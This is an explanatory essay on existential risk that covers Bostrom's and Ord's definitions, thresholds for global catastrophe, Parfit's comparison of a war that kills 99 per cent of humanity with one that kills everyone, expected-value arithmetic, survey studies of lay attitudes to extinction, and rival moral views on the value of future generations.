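# Most of humanity dying and everyone dying: why existential risk separates them, and which catastrophes are survivable

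## What do "global catastrophe", "extinction" and "existential catastrophe" mean?

Philosophers and risk researchers use the term "existential risk" for the possibility that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future in some other way. The hazards they study include asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions, pandemics, nuclear war and future technologies. They commonly distinguish sharply between a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone and one that kills everyone, even though the death tolls would be almost the same and either would be far worse than anything in recorded history. The best-known argument for this distinction comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 compared a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills all of it.

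Authors do not always use these terms in the same way. Extinction means that no humans or descendants of humanity remain alive. A near-extinction kills almost everyone but leaves some survivors. A global catastrophe is an event that does very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been, and an existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. Some existential catastrophes leave people alive. Whether a near-extinction is an existential catastrophe depends on what the survivors and their descendants manage to do afterwards.

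### Bostrom's grid of risks

Much of this vocabulary goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes the size of a risk by its scope (how large a group is at risk), its intensity (how badly each member would be affected) and its probability. Setting probability aside, Bostrom drew a grid with three levels of scope and two of intensity, and put an example in each cell.

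| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Someone steals your car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk (marked "X") |

A risk is endurable if the group it strikes can recover from the damage or find a way to cope with it. It is terminal if it annihilates the group or irreversibly cripples its members, so that they lose most of their chance of living the kind of life they want. For a single person, Bostrom counted permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison as terminal, along with death. For a people, he counted permanent enslavement along with genocide. "Terminal" has the same broad meaning in the bottom row, which is why his idea of an existential risk covers more than extinction.

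Bostrom called a global risk "endurable" if humanity could eventually recover from it, and wrote that such a risk need not be acceptable or minor. His examples include moderate global warming, severe worldwide recessions and even a "dark age" that spans the globe, provided that it passes. They also include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, both of which he called "extremely horrible". The label describes what happens to humankind as a whole, so an endurable event can still be terminal for some groups. Bostrom judged that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk, though it might be a terminal one for the targeted cities.

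A war that killed nine people in ten is hard to place on the 2002 grid. It is terminal for most of the individuals alive at the time, but for humanity it is endurable if the survivors' descendants recover and terminal if they never do. The grid has no separate axis for time, so neither axis shows the most important fact about such a war, which is whether humanity ever recovers. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) addresses this by extending the scale of scope. After personal, local and global, it adds "trans-generational", for harms that reach numerous generations, and "pan-generational", for harms that reach all or almost all future generations. It also replaces the two levels of intensity with three levels of severity, which are imperceptible, endurable and crushing. A crushing harm causes death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. An existential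 risk has to be both crushing and pan-generational. On the later grid, a war that kills nine in ten is crushing and global, perhaps trans-generational if recovery takes centuries, and existential only if the damage never ends.

### Existential risk in one sentence

Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord defined it as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord does not list extinction separately because an extinct species has no potential left. Both definitions depend on the word "potential", which is hard to define. The philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys rival ways of defining it in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), and begins by acknowledging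 that it is "not completely clear" what the notion of existential catastrophe amounts to.

Bostrom wrote of "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than "human beings" because species change, and his 2013 paper uses "humanity" as shorthand for the longer phrase. Our descendants might evolve, or alter themselves by technology, until they could no longer interbreed with people of today. *Homo sapiens* in the biologist's sense would then have ended, but this need not be a catastrophe for anyone and might even be a great improvement. For the same reason, the definition of extinction given above also requires that there be no descendants.

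Bostrom also specified that the extinction must be premature, meaning that it happens before humanity reaches technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. If humanity died out after achieving what it was capable of, its end would not fall into his class of human extinction.

A risk is different from a catastrophe, though writers often confuse them. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first existential risk that people created, because nobody could be sure of the outcome at the time, and people have to make decisions based on what they know then.

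### How bad is a global catastrophe?

"Global catastrophe" has no agreed threshold. The most often quoted figure comes from *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 essay collection edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. The book counts an event that causes 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage as a global catastrophe, but not one that causes 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage, such as a major earthquake. Bostrom and Ćirković deliberately left the range in between vague because they saw no need yet for an exact cut-off, so a pandemic that killed one million people might or might not qualify. Baum (2009), a review of the book, presents the higher figures as the definition's minimum, at about 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage.

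Other thresholds are far higher. The Global Challenges Foundation uses 10 per cent of the world's population, according to *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of research on what could kill everyone. With 8 billion people alive, that is 800 million deaths, eighty times the figure from the 2008 book. The forecasting website Metaculus has also used 10 per cent in its questions, but requires the fall in population to happen within five years. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the people then living, so it counts as a global catastrophe under the 2008 book's threshold but not under the 10 per cent one. Some researchers set no death toll and use the term only for events that overwhelm the resilience of world civilisation and cause its collapse.

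The U.S. Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, passed in December 2022 and now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of this risk, with a report to Congress due within a year and every ten years after that. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, so officials have to judge what counts as significant.

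Congress defined existential risk in the Act as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. This is much narrower than what Bostrom and Ord mean. Suppose that a war destroyed industrial civilisation and the survivors' descendants lived as subsistence farmers for the rest of the species' existence. Bostrom would call that an existential catastrophe, but under the Act it is only a global catastrophe, in the same legal category as a disaster from which the world recovers in twenty years. The Act's combined term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", is broader still, because it includes any threat that could lead to the systemic failure of critical infrastructure. The phrase "existential risk" may therefore refer to different events in a government document and in a philosophy paper.

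### Survivable and recoverable

It is easy to confuse surviving a catastrophe with recovering from it. A catastrophe is survivable if it leaves enough people alive for the species to continue. A few initial survivors are not enough, because humanity still goes extinct if they dwindle away over the next century. A catastrophe is recoverable if the survivors' descendants regain an advanced civilisation. Any recoverable catastrophe must be survivable, but people could also survive for hundreds of thousands of years without ever rebuilding what their ancestors had.

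The evidence for survival is different from the evidence for recovery, too. Survival depends on how many people remain, where they are, and whether they can feed themselves and raise children. Recovery also depends on what knowledge, tools, crops and raw materials they still have, and on how they organise themselves.

Humanity's prospects depend on slightly more than whether civilisation recovers, since a society can keep its cities and power stations and still lose those prospects. There are four combinations of whether people survive and whether their prospects do.

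| | Prospects survive | Prospects are gone |
|---|---|---|
| **People survive** | A global catastrophe with recovery | Unrecoverable collapse, or lock-in |
| **Nobody survives** | Empty or disputed | Extinction |

The top left cell includes, for example, a pandemic that kills half of humanity and is followed, after some terrible decades or centuries, by a civilisation as capable as the present one. By every definition, this is a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

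The top right cell holds the cases that the American statute leaves out of "existential risk". A civilisational collapse is the worldwide failure of government and of industrial food, water and power systems. It is unrecoverable if people survive but advanced civilisation never returns. Lock-in means that the world has settled into a state that nobody can reverse, such as a global dictatorship able to detect and crush all opposition. This could happen without a collapse and, in principle, with few deaths. Bostrom also placed here what he called plateauing, in which progress levels off permanently, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below what was possible. Plateauing could come about without any disaster that the people living through it would notice. People disagree about whether such outcomes should be grouped with extinction under the same term.

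Extinction belongs in the bottom right cell, because humanity has no prospects if it leaves no people and no descendants. The bottom left cell might still not be empty, because another species could replace us. Earth may stay habitable for about another billion years, and in that time some other animal might evolve intelligence and build a civilisation. If what matters is that intelligent life has a good future, whether or not that life is ours, then perhaps not everything would be lost. Bostrom gave reasons for not relying on this. It is far from certain that a second intelligent species would appear, and the chance shrinks if the catastrophe also kills the great apes and our other close relatives, as would happen in many extinction scenarios. A successor species might also be intelligent but lack the qualities that we have reason to value. He therefore counted every premature extinction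 of humanity as an existential catastrophe, while allowing that on some theories of value a few of them might be relatively benign.

### How many people is "almost everyone"?

Phrases such as "almost everyone dies" or "a handful of survivors" cover a wider range of outcomes than they seem to. The number of survivors is the starting population multiplied by the fraction who live. For a world of 8 billion people, the results are as follows.

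| Share of people who die | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

The number of survivors falls by a factor of 100,000 between the first row and the last. The first row leaves about as many people as lived on Earth in the mid-eighteenth century, and the second leaves roughly the population of Germany. The last row leaves only enough people to fill a small town, though they would almost certainly not all be in one place.

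These differences are hard to see in the death toll. Going from 99 per cent dead to 99.9999 per cent raises the number of deaths from 7.92 billion to just under 8 billion, an increase of about 1 per cent, while the number of survivors drops ten-thousandfold. Even in the last row, the expected number of survivors is far above one. A catastrophe would have to kill 99.99999999 per cent of people, a figure with ten nines, to bring it below one. Fewer immediate deaths could still lead to extinction if the survivors were too few or too scattered to keep the species going.

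## Why might the last one per cent of deaths matter more than the first ninety-nine?

Parfit asked his readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and he asked which of the two gaps is larger. In a world of 8 billion people, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and the second would kill only 80 million more. Parfit believed that the gap between 99 and 100 per cent is "very much greater", though he expected most people to choose the gap between peace and 99 per cent.

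Parfit's passage comes at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Bostrom's 2013 paper quotes it at length. Parfit's reason was how much time civilisation could have left. Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, whereas civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If we shrink those billion years to a single day, the 6,000 or so years of civilisation so far take about half a second. The survivors of a war that kills 99 per cent of people may have descendants who live through the rest of that time, but a war that kills everyone rules this out.

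Parfit thought that two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, which extinction would reduce more than any other event could. The other group sees little value in the mere sum but cares about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would regret extinction because the highest achievements of these kinds probably lie in future centuries. Parfit's example was non-religious ethics, which he considered the least advanced of these subjects because he thought many people had studied it systematically only since the 1960s.

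The two groups would judge some near-extinctions differently. A utilitarian could find a great deal of value in a future of contented farmers who never rebuilt a university. Someone who cares mainly about science and art would find much less in it, so whether the survivors recover matters more to them.

### Schell and Sagan on the unborn

Two American writers had made similar arguments shortly before Parfit, when fear of nuclear war was high. In *The fate of the Earth*, the journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) argued that a nuclear war that killed everyone would cause two losses at once, the death of everybody alive and the cancellation of all future generations. He called the cancellation the "second death" and, elsewhere in the book, a loss "in a sense even huger" than the deaths themselves.

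To separate extinction from the deaths of billions, Schell imagined that everyone alive became sterile. People would live out their normal lives and die at their normal times, but the species would end. Apart from the grief and hardship of the last generation, whatever is bad about this outcome must be the loss of the people who would have come later. Schell thought the exercise necessary because anyone who tries to take in billions of deaths is likely to be overwhelmed and may never notice this further loss.

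Schell also wrote that the stake in a nuclear war is, "humanly speaking, infinite", and that since a fraction of infinity is still infinity, people must treat a mere possibility of extinction as they would treat a certainty. This is the weakest part of his case. If losing the future is infinitely bad, then any act that might cause extinction is infinitely bad, however small the chance, and there is no reason to prefer a one-in-a-million risk to a one-in-two risk. Parfit's comparison also requires the value of the future to be very large but finite. A war that kills 99 per cent of people carries some risk that the survivors never recover, so if extinction were infinitely bad, that war would be too, and it would make no sense to ask which gap was larger.

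In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) reported calculations that smoke and dust from burning cities could darken and freeze much of the planet, and argued that a nuclear war might therefore kill everyone instead of several hundred million people. Some people had replied that this was a difference of only one order of magnitude. Sagan answered that counting only those who die in the war leaves out most of what extinction would mean. He assumed a constant population of about 5 billion, lifetimes of about 100 years, and a future of 10 million years for humanity, roughly the span of a successful species. Over 100,000 successive lifetimes, that makes 500 trillion people yet to come. On this measure, he wrote, the stakes are a million times greater for extinction than for a war that kills hundreds of millions.

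The factor of a million holds only if the smaller war does no lasting damage to the future, an assumption Sagan did not spell out. If a war that killed 500 million people carried even a 1 per cent risk of ending civilisation for good, and most of those future lives with it, its expected loss would be about 5 trillion lives, and extinction would be about a hundred times worse rather than a million. Sagan thought one could also measure the loss from extinction by the science and culture that would disappear, the planet's long evolutionary past, or what earlier generations had done for their descendants.

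### How many lives could the future hold?

Bostrom's figure is larger than Sagan's because Bostrom allowed humanity a billion years, a hundred times what Sagan took to be typical of a successful species. He used Parfit's figure for how long Earth will remain habitable, and assumed that at least one billion people, only an eighth of today's population, could live on it sustainably. That gives at least 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives (ten thousand trillion) of roughly a century each.

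Bostrom meant this as the most conservative of several estimates, because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. If people spread through the part of the universe they could reach, his lower bound is 10³⁴ years of biological human life. If most future minds were emulations of human brains in computer hardware, it rises to 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or about 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Both larger estimates depend on technologies that nobody has built, and the second also depends on emulations having experiences worth counting.

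Another way to estimate the length of humanity's future is to start with its chance of surviving. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* recounts the philosopher Nick Beckstead's version, which gives humanity at least a 1 per cent chance of surviving another billion years and, if it does, at least a 1 per cent chance of then surviving for 100 trillion years. Multiplying the two chances by 100 trillion years gives an expected future of at least 10 billion years. Almost all of that average comes from a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an extremely long future, so a reader who puts that chance at one in a billion would get 100,000 years from the same calculation.

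Judging the value of lost lives from their number requires some assumptions. Bostrom assumed that a life usually has significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. These are roughly the assumptions of the total view, according to which an outcome is better the greater the sum of well-being of everyone who ever lives. People who hold a person-affecting view reject the last assumption, because they think an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway.

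### The arithmetic of the two gaps

Suppose the total view is right, and count every death as one life lost. Let *F* be the number of future lives if there is no catastrophe, and let *p* be the probability that the survivors of the 99 per cent war recover that future. For simplicity, assume they recover either all of it or none of it.

Going from peace to the 99 per cent war costs 7.92 billion lives at once. It also puts the future at risk, since there is a probability of 1 − *p* that the survivors never recover. The expected loss is therefore

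7.92 billion + (1 − *p*)*F*.

Going from the 99 per cent war to extinction kills the remaining 80 million people and removes whatever chance of recovery they had. The expected loss is

0.08 billion + *pF*.

The two add up to 8 billion + *F*, which is everyone alive and everyone to come, whatever the value of *p*. The chance of recovery only decides how that fixed total divides between the two gaps. Parfit's ranking is correct if the last 1 per cent of deaths costs more than the first 99 per cent, and rearranging the two expressions gives the condition

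(2*p* − 1)*F* > 7.84 billion.

If *p* is one half or less, the left side is zero or negative, and no future is large enough to satisfy the condition. So Parfit's ranking holds on the total view only if recovery is more likely than not. He did not state this in the passage, but Hear This Idea asks readers to suppose that the remaining 1 per cent are eventually able to rebuild.

When recovery is likely, the future does not have to be very long for Parfit to be right. At *p* = 0.9, the condition holds for any *F* above 9.8 billion. A steady population of 8 billion, each living 80 years, has 100 million births a year and would pass that number in less than a century. At *p* = 0.6, *F* has to exceed 39.2 billion, which takes about four centuries. At these values of *p*, the ranking does not depend on humanity lasting a billion years or settling other planets.

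How much larger the second gap is depends on *p* as well. The following table uses Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives.

| Chance of recovery (*p*) | Lives lost, peace to 99% | Lives lost, 99% to 100% | The last 1% compared with the first 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 10¹⁴ | about 9.9 × 10¹⁵ | 99 times as bad |
| 90% | about 10¹⁵ | about 9 × 10¹⁵ | 9 times as bad |
| 50% | about 5 × 10¹⁵ | about 5 × 10¹⁵ | very slightly less bad |
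| 10% | about 9 × 10¹⁵ | about 10¹⁵ | one ninth as bad |

With a future this large, the people who die in the war hardly affect the totals, so the ratio in the last column is the odds of recovery, *p* divided by 1 − *p*. Raising *F* from 10¹⁶ to 10⁵² would not change that column. Agreeing with Parfit that the second gap is "very much greater" therefore requires confidence in recovery rather than a bigger estimate of the future. It is unclear whether he would have counted a ratio of nine to one as "very much greater".

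In the row for 90 per cent, the expected loss from the survivable war is about 10¹⁵ lives, and the 7.92 billion people it kills make up less than a hundred-thousandth of that. Nearly all of the harm comes from the one-in-ten chance that civilisation never returns, which is easy to miss in Parfit's comparison. If *F* is 10¹⁶, even a risk of about one in a million that the survivors never recover would outweigh the deaths of 99 per cent of humanity. Someone who accepts the total view and Bostrom's number therefore has almost as much reason to ask how well survivors would do as to ask whether there would be any.

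Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, has published a framework that compares two rules for choosing among efforts to reduce global catastrophic risks. If the rule is to "minimize expected deaths", the first 99 per cent of deaths matter 99 times as much as the last 1 per cent. But the last 1 per cent matter more under the rule "maximize long-term potential" if humanity would probably recover from losing the first 99.

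The all-or-nothing assumption is crude, because survivors who never rebuilt industry might still have descendants for a very long time, and those lives count on the total view. The formula can allow for this if *p* stands for the expected share of the future's value that the survivors and their descendants would realise. If they have a 40 per cent chance of full recovery, and a failed recovery still yields 30 per cent of the original future's value, the expected share is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 58 per cent. Parfit's ranking then holds even though full recovery is unlikely.

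Bostrom's conservative figure of 10¹⁶ future lives assumes a population of only a billion, and Earth supported about 800 million people in the mid-eighteenth century, before most of industrialisation. A permanently agricultural world could therefore come close to that figure if it lasted as long as he assumed, though those lives would probably be harder, and people without advanced technology could do nothing about an approaching asteroid. His larger figures depend on people living among the stars or in computers, so failure to rebuild would lose practically all of those lives.

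### Do most people disagree with Parfit?

Parfit offered no evidence for his claim that most people would find the gap between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of people greater than the gap between that war and one that kills everyone. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested the claim with samples from Britain and the United States. Their abstract gives 2,507 lay participants, but the samples in the results total 2,485.

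In an initial survey of 183 Americans, 78 per cent said that human extinction would be bad. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the need to prevent it at 6.0 on average, and their moral obligation to do so at 5.7. They expected the future to be about as good as the present, or slightly better, and those who expected a better future tended to think extinction worse.

For the main experiment, the researchers altered Parfit's wording. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations, and dropped the reference to nuclear war. They also had the lesser catastrophe kill 80 per cent of people instead of 99 per cent, to make recovery more believable. This last change should help Parfit's side, because it narrows the gap in deaths. In a population of 8 billion, the first 80 per cent is 6.4 billion deaths and the rest is 1.6 billion, a ratio of four to one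 instead of Parfit's ninety-nine to one.

Participants first ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater. The researchers counted participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between 80 and 100 per cent.

They assigned 1,251 British participants at random to one of five versions. The control version gave only the three outcomes. Another replaced humans with zebras, on the theory that people would feel less for the individual victims. A third was close to Schell's thought experiment, with 80 or 100 per cent of people becoming sterile instead of dying. In a fourth, they asked participants to remember the long-term consequences, and told them that humanity could recover and have a long future if some people survived but would have none if everyone died. In the last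 version, unless everyone died, humanity would live on for a very long time in a utopia without war, crime or sadness, after a period of recovery if 80 per cent had died.

Schubert and colleagues repeated the full experiment with 855 Americans. They also ran the control and utopia versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

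| Version | British sample | US sample | Oxford students | People working on or devoted to existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Long-term prompt | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

As Parfit predicted, about four in five members of the public thought that the first 80 per cent of deaths made more difference than the last 20, and most of the students agreed. Almost every alternative version clearly raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad. The exception was sterilisation in the American sample, where the rise from 19 to 29 per cent fell just short of statistical significance. This version most cleanly isolates the loss of future generations, so the weak replication leaves a gap in the evidence.

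The percentages exclude participants who ranked the outcomes differently. They made up 17 per cent of the British control group but about a third of the Oxford students. Some of them may have thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to live on in the ruins, or thought the world would be better off without us. If we include them, 24 of the 99 students in the control version found extinction uniquely bad, which is much closer to the figure for the general public.

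The last column is weak evidence about who is right, because many of these participants had probably already met Parfit's argument. Schubert and colleagues recruited them through the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and through online groups devoted to reducing existential risk. Still, those who had organised their priorities around preventing extinction mostly gave Parfit's answer without prompting, which suggests that the question identifies a belief that people act on.

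### How much do people want to prevent extinction?

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) later ran five studies with 2,147 participants, 143 in China and the rest in the United States. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, they report asking participants how bad extinction would be, how likely it is, and where preventing it should rank among society's other concerns. They did not use Parfit's comparison.

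Between 66 and 70 per cent of participants in three surveys thought it would be bad if humans went extinct within the next 100 years. Results were almost the same in the two countries. Between 7 and 9 per cent thought it would be good, and the rest, about a quarter, were neutral. That many neutral answers may seem surprising, though the question did not specify how extinction would happen.

The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. The averages were much higher, at 15 to 23 per cent, because some participants gave very high estimates. Coleman and colleagues warn that such estimates could depend heavily on the wording of the question and that many people struggle with probabilities. In an earlier survey, only about 3 per cent of people expected extinction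 within a century.

When the researchers asked Americans whether reducing the risk should be the highest priority of governments and society, 63 per cent agreed. The median participant wanted 11 per cent of global income to go to it, and believed the world was already spending 2 per cent. But agreeing didn't require them to give anything up. When Americans in a separate survey ranked eight issues against each other, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Participants disagreed about extinction more than any other issue, with many ranking it near the top and many near the bottom.

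Most participants in one survey thought the risk of human extinction was too small to be the very highest priority. The median American said that extinction would have to be 30 per cent likely this century to deserve that rank, and the median Chinese participant said 40 per cent. The low ranking doesn't seem to come from a belief that nothing can be done, since 92 per cent of participants believed that humanity could take actions that would at least slightly reduce the risk.

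It is hard to explain these thresholds by neglect of future people alone. A 5 per cent chance that all 8 billion people die comes to 400 million expected deaths, even without counting future lives. Someone who cared only about people alive today, and who believed the 5 per cent figure, would still have a strong reason to treat the risk as an emergency. Perhaps participants did not believe their own numbers in a way that would guide their decisions, or perhaps people do not set priorities by multiplying probabilities by stakes.

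Coleman and colleagues tried to change the thresholds in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. They first asked half the participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be for preventing it to become the highest priority. This question lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but it barely changed participants' priorities. On a scale from −3 (strongly favouring current issues such as healthcare) to +3 (strongly favouring the prevention of extinction), the average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

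A further 568 Americans took part in a study of a 10 to 15 minute lesson in expected value, the method of multiplying the probability of each outcome by how good or bad it would be. The lesson used the example of a volcanic eruption that was unlikely but still worth preparing for because it could kill so many people. The lesson did not change participants' priorities either. The abstract of the accepted manuscript, *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, describes people's judgements on this point as "relatively fixed and hard to change by reason-based interventions".

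### Neglect of the future, or concern for the victims?

Schubert and colleagues think two things explain the answers to Parfit's question. People feel strongly for the victims, so they focus on the immediate deaths, and by that measure the first 80 per cent matters most. They also don't think about the long term unless prompted, which is close to what Schell had feared. This fits the British results, in which a short reminder doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. In both countries, participants who did better on a test of whether people check their first impulse before answering were also somewhat more likely to side with Parfit.

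The reasons people gave Coleman and colleagues for thinking extinction bad also fit this account. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. Two of these concern the future. Many people seem to have such concerns but not to apply them when they choose between two death tolls.

In a post also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert concluded more cautiously that lay views may be "relatively unstable", partly because the questions are difficult and most people have not thought much about them. Both sides should therefore be careful. If a few sentences can move people towards Parfit's answer, others might move them back, and his supporters cannot treat people's second answer as true merely because they prefer it.

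The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, raised this worry after a quick reading of the paper. It asked whether the utopia version was "a bit like leading the witness", since it presents the loss in the most striking terms and offers no other way to think about it. It also doubted whether quick hypothetical choices by paid online participants tell us much about the general public. The objection to the utopia version is fair, and it also applies to the long-term prompt, which gave participants a reason for one answer and none for the other. But half of the British participants and three fifths of the Americans who read that prompt still thought the first 80 per cent of deaths made the greater difference, and they can hardly have overlooked a future they had just read about.

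Some participants may have doubted that humanity would recover. The control version did not mention recovery, and the long-term prompt mentioned it only as a possibility. By the arithmetic above, a participant who thought recovery less likely than not should have chosen the first gap even if she cared about every future life as much as Parfit did. Recovery was certain only in the utopia version, which also described a marvellous future. The jump from 50 to 77 per cent among the British could therefore reflect the happier future, the certainty of recovery, or both. A version in which humanity certainly recovers and then carries on much as it does now would help to separate these two explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

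Other participants may have thought about the future and deliberately given it less weight. When Schubert and colleagues asked their first American sample whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint. The total view requires a firm yes. Someone who is unsure of the answer can reasonably hold that the deaths of 6.4 billion people matter more than the absence of any number of people who will never exist. Some philosophers defend this moral position, and a participant who holds it has not made a mistake in reasoning. We cannot tell from the experiments how many participants held it and how many had not thought about the future.

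People may also care about the future of humanity in a way that neither reading captures. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports a first study in which participants preferred a longer human history with fewer people alive at a time, such as one million people for 300,000 years, to a shorter one. The researchers take this as a sign that people want humanity to continue for its own sake, not only for the happiness it will contain. For someone with that preference, the last 1 per cent of deaths matter because they end humanity, whether or not the survivors would ever have numbered in the billions again.

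## Does the difference hold on other moral views, or if the future is short or bad?

The case for Parfit's ranking has so far rested on the total view, a good chance of recovery, and a long and worthwhile future. Many philosophers reject the total view, and others expect the future to be short or miserable. On some of these views, the last 1 per cent of deaths matter less than Parfit thought, and on others it would be better if nobody survived.

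### If never being born harms nobody

On a person-affecting view, the absence of future generations is not in itself a loss, because people who never exist do not miss out on anything. The comparison then excludes the future lives, *F*, leaving 7.92 billion deaths in the first step and 80 million in the second. Extinction is still worse than near-extinction, but the first 99 per cent of deaths are 99 times as bad as the last 1 per cent.

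Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal point of view it does not matter when humanity disappears, because some generation has to be the last and a delay only changes which one. Lenman thinks people can reasonably want successors, but for personal and local reasons rather than because of a grand story about the species.

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a similar conclusion in 2017 from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She considered four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent many people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She accepted only the last two, because only those give a particular person grounds for complaint. On this account, if everyone freely chose to have no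 children and was content with the result, they would seem to wrong no one.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that this argument assumes what it needs to prove, namely that merely possible people have no claim to come into existence. They argue that nothing in contractualism itself rules out such a claim.

Most people who think happy lives add nothing also think it would be wrong to create someone whose life would be unbearable. Philosophers call this combination the procreation asymmetry. It holds that adding a miserable life makes the world worse, but adding a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, explains a problem with the claim about happy lives. Suppose Afryea's life has a value of 5, and we could add Beom-seok with a life worth either 5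 or 6. If "neither better nor worse" means "exactly as good", both larger worlds are exactly as good as the world with only Afryea, and so as good as each other. But the world where Beom-seok has 6 is better for him than the one where he has 5, and worse for nobody.

Defenders of the asymmetry can avoid this by saying that the larger and smaller worlds are not comparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Parfit's second step then becomes hard to measure. On this view, the happiness of the survivors' descendants cannot make survival better than extinction, however many descendants there are.

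### Reasons that do not count future happiness

Some philosophers think extinction would be terrible even if future happiness counts for nothing. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler imagined learning that he would live out his normal life but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after his death. Like Schell, he also considered a world in which everyone was infertile. Scheffler thought many people in either case would lose interest in what they were doing. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in work that would take decades to help anyone. He concluded that much of what we value now depends on our confidence that others will live after us.

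If he is right, extinction is a loss to people who are already alive, so it matters on a person-affecting view. It is a loss even to the 99 per cent who would die in either war, since their work may have a point if other people survive to continue it. But this alone is unlikely to justify Parfit's ranking. Suppose that, for each of the 8 billion people alive, having no successors is some fraction *s* as bad as dying, and that any survivors would prevent this loss. The second step is then as bad as 0.08 + 8*s* billion deaths, against 7.92 billion for the first. It is worse only if *s* is above 0.98, which would make having no successors almost as bad as dying.

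The argument is also stronger for a slow extinction than for a sudden one, because people who die without warning do not spend their last years feeling that their work is pointless. Scheffler's supporters would have to say that the work loses some of its value even though the people who did it never know. Trisel (2004), in *Human extinction and the value of our efforts*, thinks people greatly exaggerate how much the value of our efforts depends on successors, because an effort can be worthwhile even if its effects don't last forever. Curing a patient is worthwhile even if the patient's descendants eventually die out.

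In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argued instead that humanity is valuable for its own sake, much as people think a language or an animal species is worth preserving. Valuing something in this way means wanting it to continue, but not necessarily wanting as much of it as possible. Frick can therefore say that we should prevent extinction without saying that we should have more children. On his view, the last 1 per cent of deaths have special importance because they destroy humanity itself, which would survive the first 99 per cent.

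Frick's argument holds even if the survivors never rebuild civilisation, since humanity continues if they become farmers and remain so. But it gives no obvious way to compare the value of humanity with 7.92 billion deaths. Someone could agree with Frick that extinction involves a further loss and still think the deaths in the first step matter more.

Mogensen points out that treating the addition of happy people as neutral also causes a problem here. In one world, Afryea again exists alone, at 5. In a second, she has 6 and Beom-seok exists with 1, and in a third, both have 5. The third world is better than the second, because the same two people exist, with more total well-being and no inequality. But if adding happy people is neutral, the third is not better than the first. So the second cannot be better than the first either, even though Afryea gains and the only other change is supposedly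 neutral. In the same way, adding billions of neutral lives might cancel whatever good there is in humanity's survival.

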